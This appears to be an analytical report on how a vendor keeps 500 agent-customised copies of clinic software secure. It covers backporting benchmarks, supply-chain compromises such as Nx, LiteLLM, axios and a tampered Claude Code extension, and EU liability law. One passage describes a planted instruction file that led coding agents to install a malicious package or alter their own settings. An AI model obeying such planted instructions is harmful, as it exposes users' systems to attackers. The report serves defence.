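One developer can update a large amount of affected code when it is all in one place, as in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's repository includes thousands of drivers, which let the system use particular pieces of hardware. When developers change shared code, they often have to update many drivers to match. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such change to the sound drivers. A single developer did most of the work, in nearly 200 commits within one release cycle.

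But having the code in one place doesn't always make updates quick. Among larger efforts to replace one function with another, 70% of those confined to one directory finished within a single release, compared with about 10% of those that touched ten or more directories. Developers introduced a new function for copying text in 2015, and 49 people submitted 159 changes before they could remove the old one.

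The open-source figures could also understate the problem. Lefeuvre and colleagues excluded cases in which the fork no longer had one of the files that the fix changed, which removed 43% of the combinations they had at that stage. Some of those forks may have had the same flaw in another file, as the Leeds copy does. Most forks have a maintainer who knows that one program, while the vendor's three reviewers can't know all 500. Public databases also record flaws in well-known projects, but nobody outside the vendor is likely to be recording flaws in its clinics' copies.

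Owning every copy therefore solves the problem of getting people to act. It doesn't help much with deciding what to change in each program.

### Adapting the fix

Git's cherry-pick command applies one commit to another version of a program. It relies on the code looking similar in both versions, and *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) notes that it often fails when their structure has diverged.

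A fix copied from one program to another can fail even where the surrounding code looks the same. Pan and colleagues describe a fix that Neovim took from Vim. Both programs had the same bug in nearly the same function, but the fix relied on a function that Neovim had renamed, a function that took a different type of input in Neovim, and an error message that had a different name there. The lines around the bug showed none of these differences, but the compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, reported them as errors. Pan and colleagues built a tool that passes such errors to a language model. If a name no longer exists, the tool also shows the model how each program does the same job elsewhere in its code. The tool repaired more than twice as many faulty adaptations as the best alternative.

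Backporting means adapting a fix to another version of a program, usually an older one. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools on 634 security fixes for C and C++ programs. The best was PortGPT, an agent that used the 2024 model GPT-4o.

| What had to change in the fix | Number of fixes | PortGPT's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162 | 85.2% |
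| Only its location | 297 | 74.4% |
| Names and similar details | 79 | 49.4% |
| Logic or structure | 96 | 24.0% |

A result was counted as a success only if it closely matched the developers' own fix, so some failures may have been valid alternatives. PortGPT succeeded with 74.1% of fixes that changed one file but only 26.3% of those that changed more than five. In one case, it had to adapt a Linux fix for GrapheneOS, a phone operating system. The fix involved a chain of four functions, but PortGPT edited some definitions and left out all eight changes to the implementation code.

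PortGPT also failed on about 15% of the fixes that needed no adaptation. A vendor should try ordinary tools first and use an agent only for the copies where they fail. Even using an agent for every copy would be cheap. PortGPT took about two minutes and cost $0.38 per fix, which comes to $190 for 500 copies.

*BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) evaluated agents on 202 fixes for programs in Python, Java and JavaScript by running tests on the adapted programs instead of comparing the code with the developers' version. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, solved 70.8% of the tasks. It solved 91.1% of the Python tasks but fewer than half of those in Java and JavaScript. It solved 20 of the 32 tasks where the fix needed new logic or structure.

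Current models would very probably do better on both benchmarks, just as newer AI reviewers find more bugs. But they may still succeed less often as the code diverges, because heavily changed copies give the agent more to work out.

A single vulnerability can also need several patches. *COMPASS* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about 41% of vulnerabilities do. A later patch may complete an unfinished repair or correct a flaw that the first patch introduced. The vendor would need a record of which patches each clinic has received, since a copy with only the first might still have the original vulnerability or have a new one.

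### Fixes that pass the tests but don't work

The best agent in BackportBench failed on 59 fixes. In 38 of these cases, the program still passed the tests it had passed before but failed the test for the vulnerability. A vendor that ran only the older tests would have accepted 181 of the agent's fixes, and 38 of them, or 21%, would have left the vulnerability in place.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models write security fixes from scratch. Only 24.8% of the fixes were fully correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.83 for preserving what the program did and 0.25 for removing the vulnerability.

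A compiler can't catch these failures reliably either. Yang, Liu and colleagues gave models old Linux drivers to update for a newer kernel. DeepSeek Flash made the same change as the kernel's developers in 41.0% of cases where the old driver no longer compiled, but in 3.3% of cases where it still did. The second figure rose to 10.4% when the researchers pointed out which code was out of date. The vendor should expect much better results, because it would tell its agents exactly what to repair. But the appointment flaw also causes no error message, so an agent that overlooks Hull's group-class page will get no warning.

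A fix can even create a flaw in some copies but not others. Yang, Liu and colleagues describe a developer who used an automatic rule to update seven Linux drivers for LED lights. The rule worked for three, but in the other four it tied the light to the wrong device, so the kernel could use memory it had already released. The code compiled, and the fault remained for more than four years. The same problem could arise in York's copy, where a check that is right for most clinics would be wrong.

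The vendor needs a test that attacks the program, for example by logging in as one invented patient and asking for another's appointment. The attack should succeed on the old version and fail on the repaired one. Leeds may use a different form of link, which would make the attack fail even without the repair, and running it on the old version would reveal this. York would also need a test that checks whether a parent can still open a child's appointment.

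Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested 45 of their fixes with attacks of this kind. PortGPT's version blocked the attack and passed the developers' test in 36 cases. When the researchers gave the agent the results of the failed checks and let it retry for up to four rounds, it completed only one more fix. These 45 were fixes for which the researchers could build a working attack, so they may not be typical.

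After deployment, the vendor would have to run the attack again on the version the clinic is using, because a server may still be running the old program, or another agent that started work before the repair may have overwritten it. Keeping the attack among the clinic's permanent tests would catch an overwritten repair.

### Fifteen copies out of 500

Suppose an agent repairs each copy correctly with a probability of 97%, which is better than either benchmark's overall result. The expected number of copies that stay vulnerable is:

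500 × 0.03 = 15

If the failures are independent, the chance that all 500 repairs work is:

0.97⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000024

The agent's chance of repairing every copy is about 2 in 10 million. To have an even chance, it would need a success rate of 99.86% on each copy.

The failures may well not be independent. In an extreme case, there might be a 3% chance that the agent misunderstands the fix and gets it wrong everywhere. The expected number of vulnerable copies would still be 15, but the actual number would be either 0 or 500. More plausibly, the fix would fail across groups of related copies, such as all the clinic copies the vendor made from the Leeds version. Grouped failures are easier to deal with, because once the vendor finds one, it knows where to look for others.

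The vendor can't tell from a high average which 15 clinics are still at risk. If it knew, it could switch off the appointment page in those copies and have a person repair them. The table compares a better agent with a better check, again assuming independent failures.

| Repairs that work | Failures that the check catches | Expected number of undetected vulnerable copies | Chance of having none |
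|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 15 | About 2 in 10 million |
| 99% | None | 5 | 0.7% |
| 97% | 95% | 0.75 | 47% |

Adding the check helps more than cutting the agent's failures by two-thirds, but it also creates some work. If the check wrongly rejected 5% of the good repairs, the three reviewers would have to examine about 38 copies, including 14 real failures. At half an hour each, this would take 19 of their 60 hours, which is manageable for an occasional security fix.

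Undetected failures also accumulate. If each fix worked on 97% of the 500 copies and failures were random, then after 20 fixes, about 228 copies would lack at least one. If the fixes always failed on the most heavily changed copies, fewer clinics would be affected, but each would collect many vulnerabilities, like the fork with 100 possible missing fixes.

### Building every version from one source

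A software product line is a family of programs that a vendor builds from one managed source. The vendor lists the features that can vary and the rules for combining them, such as a rule that group classes require online booking. Each clinic has a short list of choices, and a tool uses it to assemble the clinic's program from the shared parts. The clinics can still have different code, but nobody edits a finished copy.

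With a product line, the vendor would repair the appointment check once and rebuild all 500 programs. Parents' access would be a named feature in the same source, so whoever wrote the fix could see that York needed an exception. The vendor would still have to test and deploy them all, but it wouldn't have to search each program for a renamed function.

With a single source, however, somebody has to fit every request into the common design. Twenty independent yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 different programs. The vendor only has to support the 500 combinations that its clinics use, but a repair may work in 499 of them and fail in the last. A mistake in the shared source also reaches every clinic at once. Developers still have to adapt code that depends on the shared parts. In Linux, about 5,300 driver files use the most popular shared library, and a change to it could affect any of them.

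Forking lets an agent give Leeds what it wants today without considering York. A product line would have to accommodate the clinics' thousands of requests a year, which would be practical only if many were variations on the same idea and the vendor could recognise them. Agents might help the vendor spot them, much as Decagon's engineers look for a version of a feature that later customers can use.

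A product line seems clearly better for anything that controls access to patients' records, because a missed repair could do serious harm and few clinics need an unusual rule. Free forking is easier to defend for the layout of a page or a weekly report. A vendor could combine the two by limiting customisation to an outer layer.

### Has divergence become cheap?

The evidence supports part of Danjou's bet that agents can carry each customer's changes forward to new releases. Adapting a fix now costs very little, and agents usually succeed if the surrounding code hasn't changed much. They do much worse when the code's structure has changed, as it would after years of free forking.

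The benchmarks don't quite test the bet. Their agents were new to each program, while the vendor's agents could have notes on what an earlier agent changed and why. Merging every day would also keep the differences between versions smaller than many of those in the benchmarks. On the other hand, a new release might contain hundreds of changes, some of which conflict with what the clinic asked for, whereas a security fix is a small, well-defined change with a known purpose.

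Agents have made it easy to attempt a repair in every copy, but the vendor still has to find out where the attempt failed. With ten copies, a small team could check each repair by hand and reasonably accept the risk now. With 500 copies, the team would first need attack tests that work on every copy and an accurate record of the fixes each clinic has received.

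## What do supply-chain incidents show about code that few people read?

Much of the code in a clinic's program comes from people outside the vendor. The vendor's three reviewers don't read that code, and neither do most of the other people who use it. A malicious update to it can get into every clinic's copy without anyone at the vendor doing anything unusual, even though a security fix may fail in some copies.

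A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program before it reaches its user. For the clinics' software, this includes:

- the packages that the program uses, and the packages that those packages use
- the build system, which fetches the packages, assembles each clinic's program and deploys it
- the tools that the vendor's staff and agents work with, such as editors, extensions and files of instructions for agents
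- the template, meaning the original program from which the vendor made its 500 copies
- the AI model, which writes code and chooses packages

### How one package gets into 500 programs

Suppose the clinics' program sends text messages with one package, which relies on another to check phone numbers. The second package is an indirect dependency, and the vendor, which chose only the first, may never have heard of it. Each repository lists the versions it accepts, perhaps as "2.3 or anything newer". If an attacker publishes a malicious version 2.4, the build system will include it in every copy it builds from then on. Some packages also run code during installation, so the malware can act before anyone starts the clinic's program.

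The copies won't all have the same versions. The vendor may have built the Leeds program on Monday with version 2.3 and the York program on Wednesday with 2.4. An agent may have kept Hull on 2.1 because a newer version broke its group classes.

Programmers get most JavaScript packages from the public registry npm and most Python packages from another, PyPI. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on either and that neither reviews first-time uploads. Attackers can also take over a package that is already popular.

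### The workflow that Nx merged

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects. On 21 August 2025, its developers merged a pull request containing an insecure workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a project. About six hours later, security researcher Adnan Khan publicly pointed out the flaw, according to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. The Nx team tried to remove the workflow the next afternoon, but an outdated branch (a parallel version of the project) still contained it. On 24 August, an attacker used the workflow to steal a token (a kind of password for programs) that let its holder publish Nx packages.

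Two days later the attacker published malicious versions of eight packages. Somebody reported the problem on GitHub after about two hours, and npm removed the packages about two hours after that. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, puts the total time at just over five hours. By then, the malware had collected credentials from many of the computers that installed it and posted them publicly. BeyondMachines cites the security firm Wiz's count of more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files.

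People reading the code found this flaw quickly, but only after it had been merged. The repair then missed a branch, just as the vendor's appointment fix could miss Hull's group-class page.

Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that spreads by itself. It steals credentials and can use them to publish infected versions of more packages, which can then steal more credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 compromised npm packages across three incidents that year, including Nx. npm has since tightened its rules, but attackers still put the worm into a release of the tensorlake package in October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

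Another 2026 campaign hit 639 versions of 323 packages in the @antv family. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, notes that the malware stole credentials even if someone cancelled the installation after the first script had run. To catch it by reading, a person would have had to read the update before installing it.

### LiteLLM's clean repository

Programs use the Python package LiteLLM to send requests to different companies' AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran as part of their build (notice reproduced in Middle East Technical University, *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*). The build system also held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, had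 already connected the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that the attackers compromised KICS, a product of the security company Checkmarx, by the same route.

VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that the malicious code was only in the packages on PyPI, so someone could have read every line of LiteLLM's public repository without finding it.

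The malware was discovered mostly by luck. At a company called FutureSearch, a plug-in for an AI code editor installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. A bug in the malware made it copy itself until the computer ran out of memory. This happened 69 minutes after the attackers published their first version, according to Integrity360's timeline. Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code.

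AI helped with the response to the LiteLLM attack. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, had Claude inspect a fresh copy of the package. Claude confirmed that it contained malicious code and suggested whom to contact. Meanwhile, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the attack with spam and used stolen accounts to close it. PyPI quarantined the packages three hours after the first upload, according to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for British health organisations.

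So reading would have helped only if someone had read the published package. No one would have needed to read every release, because a tool could have compared the package with the repository and reported the extra file.

### The dependency added to axios

A week later, an attacker took over axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, after tricking its lead maintainer with a fake Slack workspace and an online meeting. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports that 174,000 other npm packages depend on axios. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about three hours and that the first confirmed infection came within about 90 seconds.

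The attacker's only change to axios was to add a dependency whose name imitated that of a well-known package. When someone installed axios, the new dependency installed malware that gave the attacker control of the computer. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports infections among the security firm's customers, mainly on developers' computers and in containers (bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run).

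A reviewer who compared the new version with the old one would have had only one change to investigate, and might well have become suspicious. Reading the installed files afterwards would have been useless because, as United Nations University warns, the malware replaced the evidence with an innocent-looking file.

### A tampered extension in Cursor

The longest of these attacks began with stolen records of coding agents' work. Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents built in. It kept traces of the agents' sessions and shared some of them with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that an attacker obtained Fireworks' access key and copied traces, a few of which contained credentials that nobody had removed. Those credentials let the attacker into some of Cursor's internal tools, which contained more credentials.

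On 29 October 2026, an attacker planted tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the storage that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received one. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), so developers could get the malware without installing anything new. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that on most computers the malware lacked the administrator rights it needed to give the attacker remote access, but it still sent the attacker information about the computer.

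*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder's activity, while an outside security firm, Phorion, found the backdoor in Cursor's copies of the Claude Code extension. Reading Anthropic's code wouldn't have revealed the backdoor, because Anthropic had neither built nor published the tampered copies. Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor gets its extensions, never held them either. Automatically comparing Cursor's copies with the originals would have shown the difference.

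Searching the stored traces for credentials might have stopped the attack much earlier, and Cursor has since expanded such searches. This also matters for the clinic vendor, which has good reasons to keep records of what its agents changed in each copy and why. Those records could easily contain passwords to patients' data.

### Faults that come with the template

Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae are all forks of Microsoft's editor VS Code, and they inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions. The security firm Koi found that many of the recommended extensions didn't exist in Open VSX, the registry these forks use, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. An attacker could have claimed one of the missing names, and the editors would then have recommended the attacker's extension to their users.

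Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* says the organisation behind Open VSX quickly checked the names and took further precautions, though some of the editors' makers hadn't responded. Neither account reports an attack.

The list was correct in VS Code and became dangerous only when other companies used it with a different registry. Giving York's program the Leeds refund rule is the same kind of mistake. A person reading the list would probably have seen nothing odd, since the names belonged to real extensions. A short program that looked up each name in the new registry would have found the problem. Whenever the vendor makes a new copy, it could run similar checks on the settings that depend on where the program runs.

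### Packages that models invent

AI models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malware under such a name and wait for an agent to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

Spracklen and colleagues, whose work Churilov summarises and repeats, used 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were to packages that did not exist, compared with 21.7% from open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names, 81% of which were each invented by only one model.

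In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 replies. The rate of false package references ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was now within the commercial models' range at 4.8%. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

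Such attacks still seem to be rare. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and names that Churilov had accidentally published were no more likely to be taken than unpublished ones. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once been used for malware, which the registries had removed, and somebody uploaded malware under another of the names after the test.

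Suppose one in twenty of the clinic vendor's 5,000 weekly changes adds a package, and 4% of those packages don't exist. Its agents would invent about ten package names a week. Nearly all of these would be harmless, because the installation would fail and the agent would try something else. If somebody had registered 1% of the names, the agents would install about five unintended packages a year, most of them probably not malicious. This estimate is rough, because the models Churilov tested answered each prompt once and are no longer the newest, and agents working on an existing program may mostly use familiar packages.

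Checking that a package exists isn't enough, since the dangerous names are the ones that somebody has registered. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the suspicious names were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. That may overstate the danger, because their examples include "faiss", which is also the correct name to use in code for a package that PyPI lists under a slightly different name. Churilov found 26 such names in an earlier count.

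*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is writing. The vendor could also let agents install only packages from an approved list. A person would check a new package's history once, and the decision would apply to all 500 copies. Checking the history is much less work than reading the package's code, and it would catch most invented names.

### What part did AI play?

Agents create the risk of invented packages themselves, but in the accounts of the four main attacks, the original weakness is never attributed to an agent. AI had no part in how the attacker took over axios. In the LiteLLM case, the victim made an AI product, and an AI editor's plug-in brought the malware onto at least one computer, but the attackers got in through an ordinary build system.

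Other incidents did exploit agents. The Nx malware used AI command-line tools already installed on its victims' computers to look for valuable information, which Kurmi calls the first documented case of its kind. In the Cursor attack, the agents' stored traces contained the credentials that let the attacker in.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* describes a case from October 2026 that targeted an agent directly. The security company Forever found a file of instructions for coding agents in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but directed Codex to install a malicious package, which Forever's own product blocked. When the researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. In tests with a similar file, Claude Code made a harmful change to its own settings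 about half the time.

A careful reader would probably have noticed something wrong in the instructions, but nobody knew the file existed. The vendor would be wise to treat instruction files as code and have a person approve every change, because one file could direct the agents working on all 500 copies. There would be few such files to review, and they are written in plain language.

Amazon says that attackers' use of generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). If malware becomes tidier, a quick look at an update will catch less of it, and fewer attacks may be discovered through bugs in the attacker's code.

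### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning a dependency means specifying one exact version, usually with a digital fingerprint of its contents, instead of accepting anything newer. LiteLLM's official container had pinned versions, so its users escaped the attack. The pins have to cover indirect dependencies too, or a plug-in can still bring in a new version of a package the vendor has never heard of. Pinning can also fail because of flaws in package managers, the tools that install packages. VentureBeat reports that researchers found conditions in which these protections didn't work in four of them. Three of the four fixed the problem within weeks.

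Pinning a dependency to one version protects a program only until somebody changes the pin, and the vendor's agents would change pins every week. A waiting period makes those changes safer by blocking any version until it has been public for, say, a day. Heaton (2026) points out in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* that a list of approved extensions wouldn't have helped Cursor's users, since Claude Code would have been on it.

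The table shows which defences would have protected a user who applied them strictly. (The last column is about provenance records, which identify the source code and build process behind a release.)

| Attack | Time available | Exact pins | One-day wait | Required provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | 4 to 5 hours | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| LiteLLM | 3 hours | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| axios | 3 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for the current version line |
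| Claude Code extension | 11 hours | Yes, with automatic updates off | Yes | Yes, if the editor had checked that Anthropic built it |

A one-day wait looks like the best trade-off of these, but it relies on someone else finding the malware in time. If everyone had waited a day, the LiteLLM malware wouldn't have crashed FutureSearch's computer. Security firms would still examine new releases during the wait, but they might miss some malware. The Hacker News reports in *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) that the package recorded millions of downloads before it was removed. Its malicious code ran when a program used the package, so it avoided checks that look only at installation.

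Waiting also delays security fixes. The vendor could allow exceptions for these if a person confirms that the release fixes a known vulnerability. Attackers would have an incentive to describe their malware as an urgent fix, so an agent shouldn't be able to grant the exception by itself.

### Bills of materials and provenance records

A software bill of materials is a list of every package in a program, with its version. It would have made the response to these attacks much faster, though it wouldn't have stopped any of them. If axios were in the clinics' software, the vendor would need to know which copies had the malicious version. Searching 500 lists would take seconds. Checking all 500 copies by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 83 hours, which is more than the three reviewers have in a week.

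The vendor would have to make each list at build time, because the axios malware hid its traces afterwards. The vendor would also need a separate list of the tools on its developers' computers, since a bill of materials for the Leeds program wouldn't include an extension in a developer's code editor.

A provenance record is a signed record of what software was built from, by which process and when. It is useful when an attacker steals a credential but can't control the build, provided that some tool refuses to install packages without a record. The last genuine release of axios had come through an automated process on GitHub, while the attacker published the malicious ones with a stolen token. An installer that accepted only releases from that process would have rejected them. npm accepted the token, which is why VentureBeat lists axios as a failure of the security measures introduced after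 Shai-Hulud.

Nx switched to trusted publishing after it was attacked, according to Plushcap's *S1ngularity*. With this system, a registry accepts releases from a particular automated process, so the project doesn't have to store a token that someone could steal. But *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a fault in npm's version that affected packages with 10 million downloads.

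Provenance records are also little help if the attacker controls the build. *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026, attackers distributed malicious versions of two Ethersphere programs through the project's own release process. A provenance record for such a release could be accurate, since the malware did come from the project's usual process.

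The clinic vendor could also keep provenance records for its own copies. The record for the Leeds program, for example, would list the agent, packages and template used to make it. If the vendor later discovered a fault in one of these, it could find every copy made with the faulty component.

### Do differing copies protect the clinics?

Differences between customers' copies of the software might limit the damage from a malicious package, because some copies wouldn't contain it and others would have an older version.

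The axios attack shows that running different versions can offer little protection. *Axios compromised* (Meenakshi and Raj, 2026) reports that the attacker poisoned the current version line and an older one within 39 minutes. A clinic on the older line would still have been at risk if its program accepted new releases. Copies with quite different code may also rely on the same packages, especially if one model chose the packages for all of them.

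The timing of updates matters more than how different the copies are. Suppose each of the 500 copies uses a package and fetches its newest version once a day, at times spread evenly over 24 hours. If a malicious version is available for three hours, about 63 copies will install it. If it is available for 11 hours, about 229 will. If one nightly job updates every copy at once, either all of them install it or none do. The malicious axios versions were available from 1:21 to 4:25 a.m. British time, so a job that ran at 2 a.m. that night could have infected all 500.

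The vendor could update a few copies first and the rest a day later, combining some of the benefit of variety with a waiting period. But in most of these attacks, the attackers were trying to steal credentials. If the same build system holds the passwords for every clinic, a single infected copy at Leeds could be enough to let an attacker reach York and Hull, however different their programs were. Giving each clinic's build its own short-lived credentials would do more to contain such an attack than letting the code diverge.

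## Who answers when unread code fails?

Suppose one of the vendor's 500 clinics is in Dublin, so European Union law applies to it. The clinic asks the vendor to let carers view and cancel appointments for the people they look after. The coding agent writes code that checks that the user is a registered carer, but not that the carer looks after that patient. The tests pass because they involve only one carer and one patient. An AI reviewer finds nothing wrong, and an employee approves the change without reading it. A month later, a carer opens a neighbour's appointment, reads the doctor's notes and cancels her urgent scan out of spite. By the time the clinic notices, the neighbour's illness has become harder to treat.

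She might blame the vendor, the clinic that asked for the change, the employee who approved it, the company whose model wrote the code, or the developer of the open-source package that handles logins. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the law isn't ready for such cases. The article responds to StrongDM's practice of releasing software whose code nobody reads. According to the article, nobody knows who is liable when such software fails, what a vendor should tell customers about how its agents work, or what the contract should promise.

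On liability to an injured patient, European law is much clearer than the article suggests.

### Liability without carelessness

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes the manufacturer liable if the patient proves that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even if it runs on the vendor's servers and customers only reach it over the internet.

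A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a security vulnerability can be enough to make it defective. The test concerns the program, so liability for a defect doesn't depend on whether anyone read the code. This is an exception to the Stanford article's claim that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work.

The directive covers products that first go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left unclear what counted as a product. A substantially modified product counts as a new one, so if the Dublin clinic has used its program since 2024, a large enough change would probably bring the program under the new rules.

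The new rules cover only some of the harm that the missing check could cause.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's illness gets worse | Yes | Negligence, under national law |
| A neighbour reads her notes | Not by itself | Data protection law |
| She develops a medically certified psychological illness | Yes, if it affects her general health | Data protection law |
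| The clinic loses income | No | The clinic's contract with the vendor |
| The clinic's records become corrupted | No, because they are for professional use | The clinic's contract with the vendor |

Access-control errors mostly expose information, the harm the directive leaves out. The patient would instead seek compensation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The clinic would normally be the controller, which decides why and how to use patients' data, and the vendor would be the processor, which handles the data for the clinic. She could claim against the clinic if it had broken the regulation, and against the vendor if it had failed in a processor's own duties, which include keeping data secure.

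### Proving a defect in code nobody has read

A patient can't see the vendor's repository and probably couldn't understand it. The directive therefore lets her ask the court for evidence. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the vendor must disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets and prevent searches for unspecified evidence. The vendor may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present the evidence in an easily understood form. The evidence might include the clinic's request, the code change, the test results and the employee's approval.

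The court presumes that the program was defective if the vendor doesn't comply, if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Even after full disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient has shown that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions, but that is hard to do if none of its staff can explain the program.

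The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the vendor has, so a vendor might be tempted to keep few records. That would be risky, because without test results it would have little to defend itself with. People can usually bring claims up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. At ten changes a week, one clinic's copy would change 5,200 times in ten years.

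The vendor also can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the flaw. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect was impossible to discover, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not by what the manufacturer knew. Member states may restrict this defence further. Here, a test with two carers and two patients would have exposed the missing check. The vendor can't argue that the defect appeared after the original sale, because its own update introduced it, and the neighbour's spite doesn't reduce what the vendor owes.

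A judgment about one copy might count against others. The directive's introductory text says a court may find a product defective without examining its actual defect if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This is simple to apply to identical pacemakers, but it is less clear whether 500 diverging programs form a series. A patient in Cork would still have a good argument if the Cork clinic's copy contained the same carers' page.

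### The clinic, the model's maker and the package's author

Asking for a change doesn't make the clinic a manufacturer. But the European Union's definition includes anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name on a product, so the patient could argue that the clinic is one if the booking page showed only the clinic's logo. The definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A European clinic that dropped the vendor and had agents write its own booking program, as Greenleaf did when it replaced Salesforce, could therefore be liable to its patients as a manufacturer.

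The author of the login package is probably not liable, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds such a package into its product is still liable for the package's defects. If the package came from a company, the patient could claim the whole amount from either business, and the one that paid could try to recover a share from the other. A vendor can give up its right to recover that share in its contract with a small software maker.

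The model provider's liability is less certain. Companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers of those systems, and a company that makes a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A model that answers patients' questions inside the clinic's program could be a component. A model that only wrote the code isn't part of the finished program, so it looks more like a tool. The patient would have to argue that the coding agent was a defective product and that it caused her injury, even though the vendor had a chance to check its work. A claim against the vendor would be much easier to make. Whether the vendor could then recover anything from the model provider would depend mainly on their contract.

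The directive makes certain businesses liable, but not the employee who approved the change. That employee may still be held responsible under other laws or by the employer.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Liability law compensates people after an injury, whereas the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to make products secure and keep them secure. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that the Act covers software that users receive and run on their own systems, for example by installing it. The Act usually does not cover software that only runs remotely.

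If the vendor runs the program, and the Dublin clinic and its patients use it only through a web browser, the Act probably doesn't apply, but the liability directive does. If the vendor also supplies a phone app that can't work without the vendor's servers, the Act covers both the app and the server software it needs.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities and other severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a full notification, and 14 days after a fix becomes available to send a final report. For other severe incidents, the final report is due within a month. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect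 on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the EU market.

If the Act covered the clinic's program, the cancelled scan would probably start the reporting deadlines, because someone used the flaw maliciously and harmed a patient. A researcher finding the same flaw in good faith wouldn't start them. The deadlines are so short that the exact starting time matters. By the Commission's reading, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain. But the reporting platform doesn't record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so the vendor would need its own proof of when it became aware. It would also be searching the other 499 copies for the flaw.

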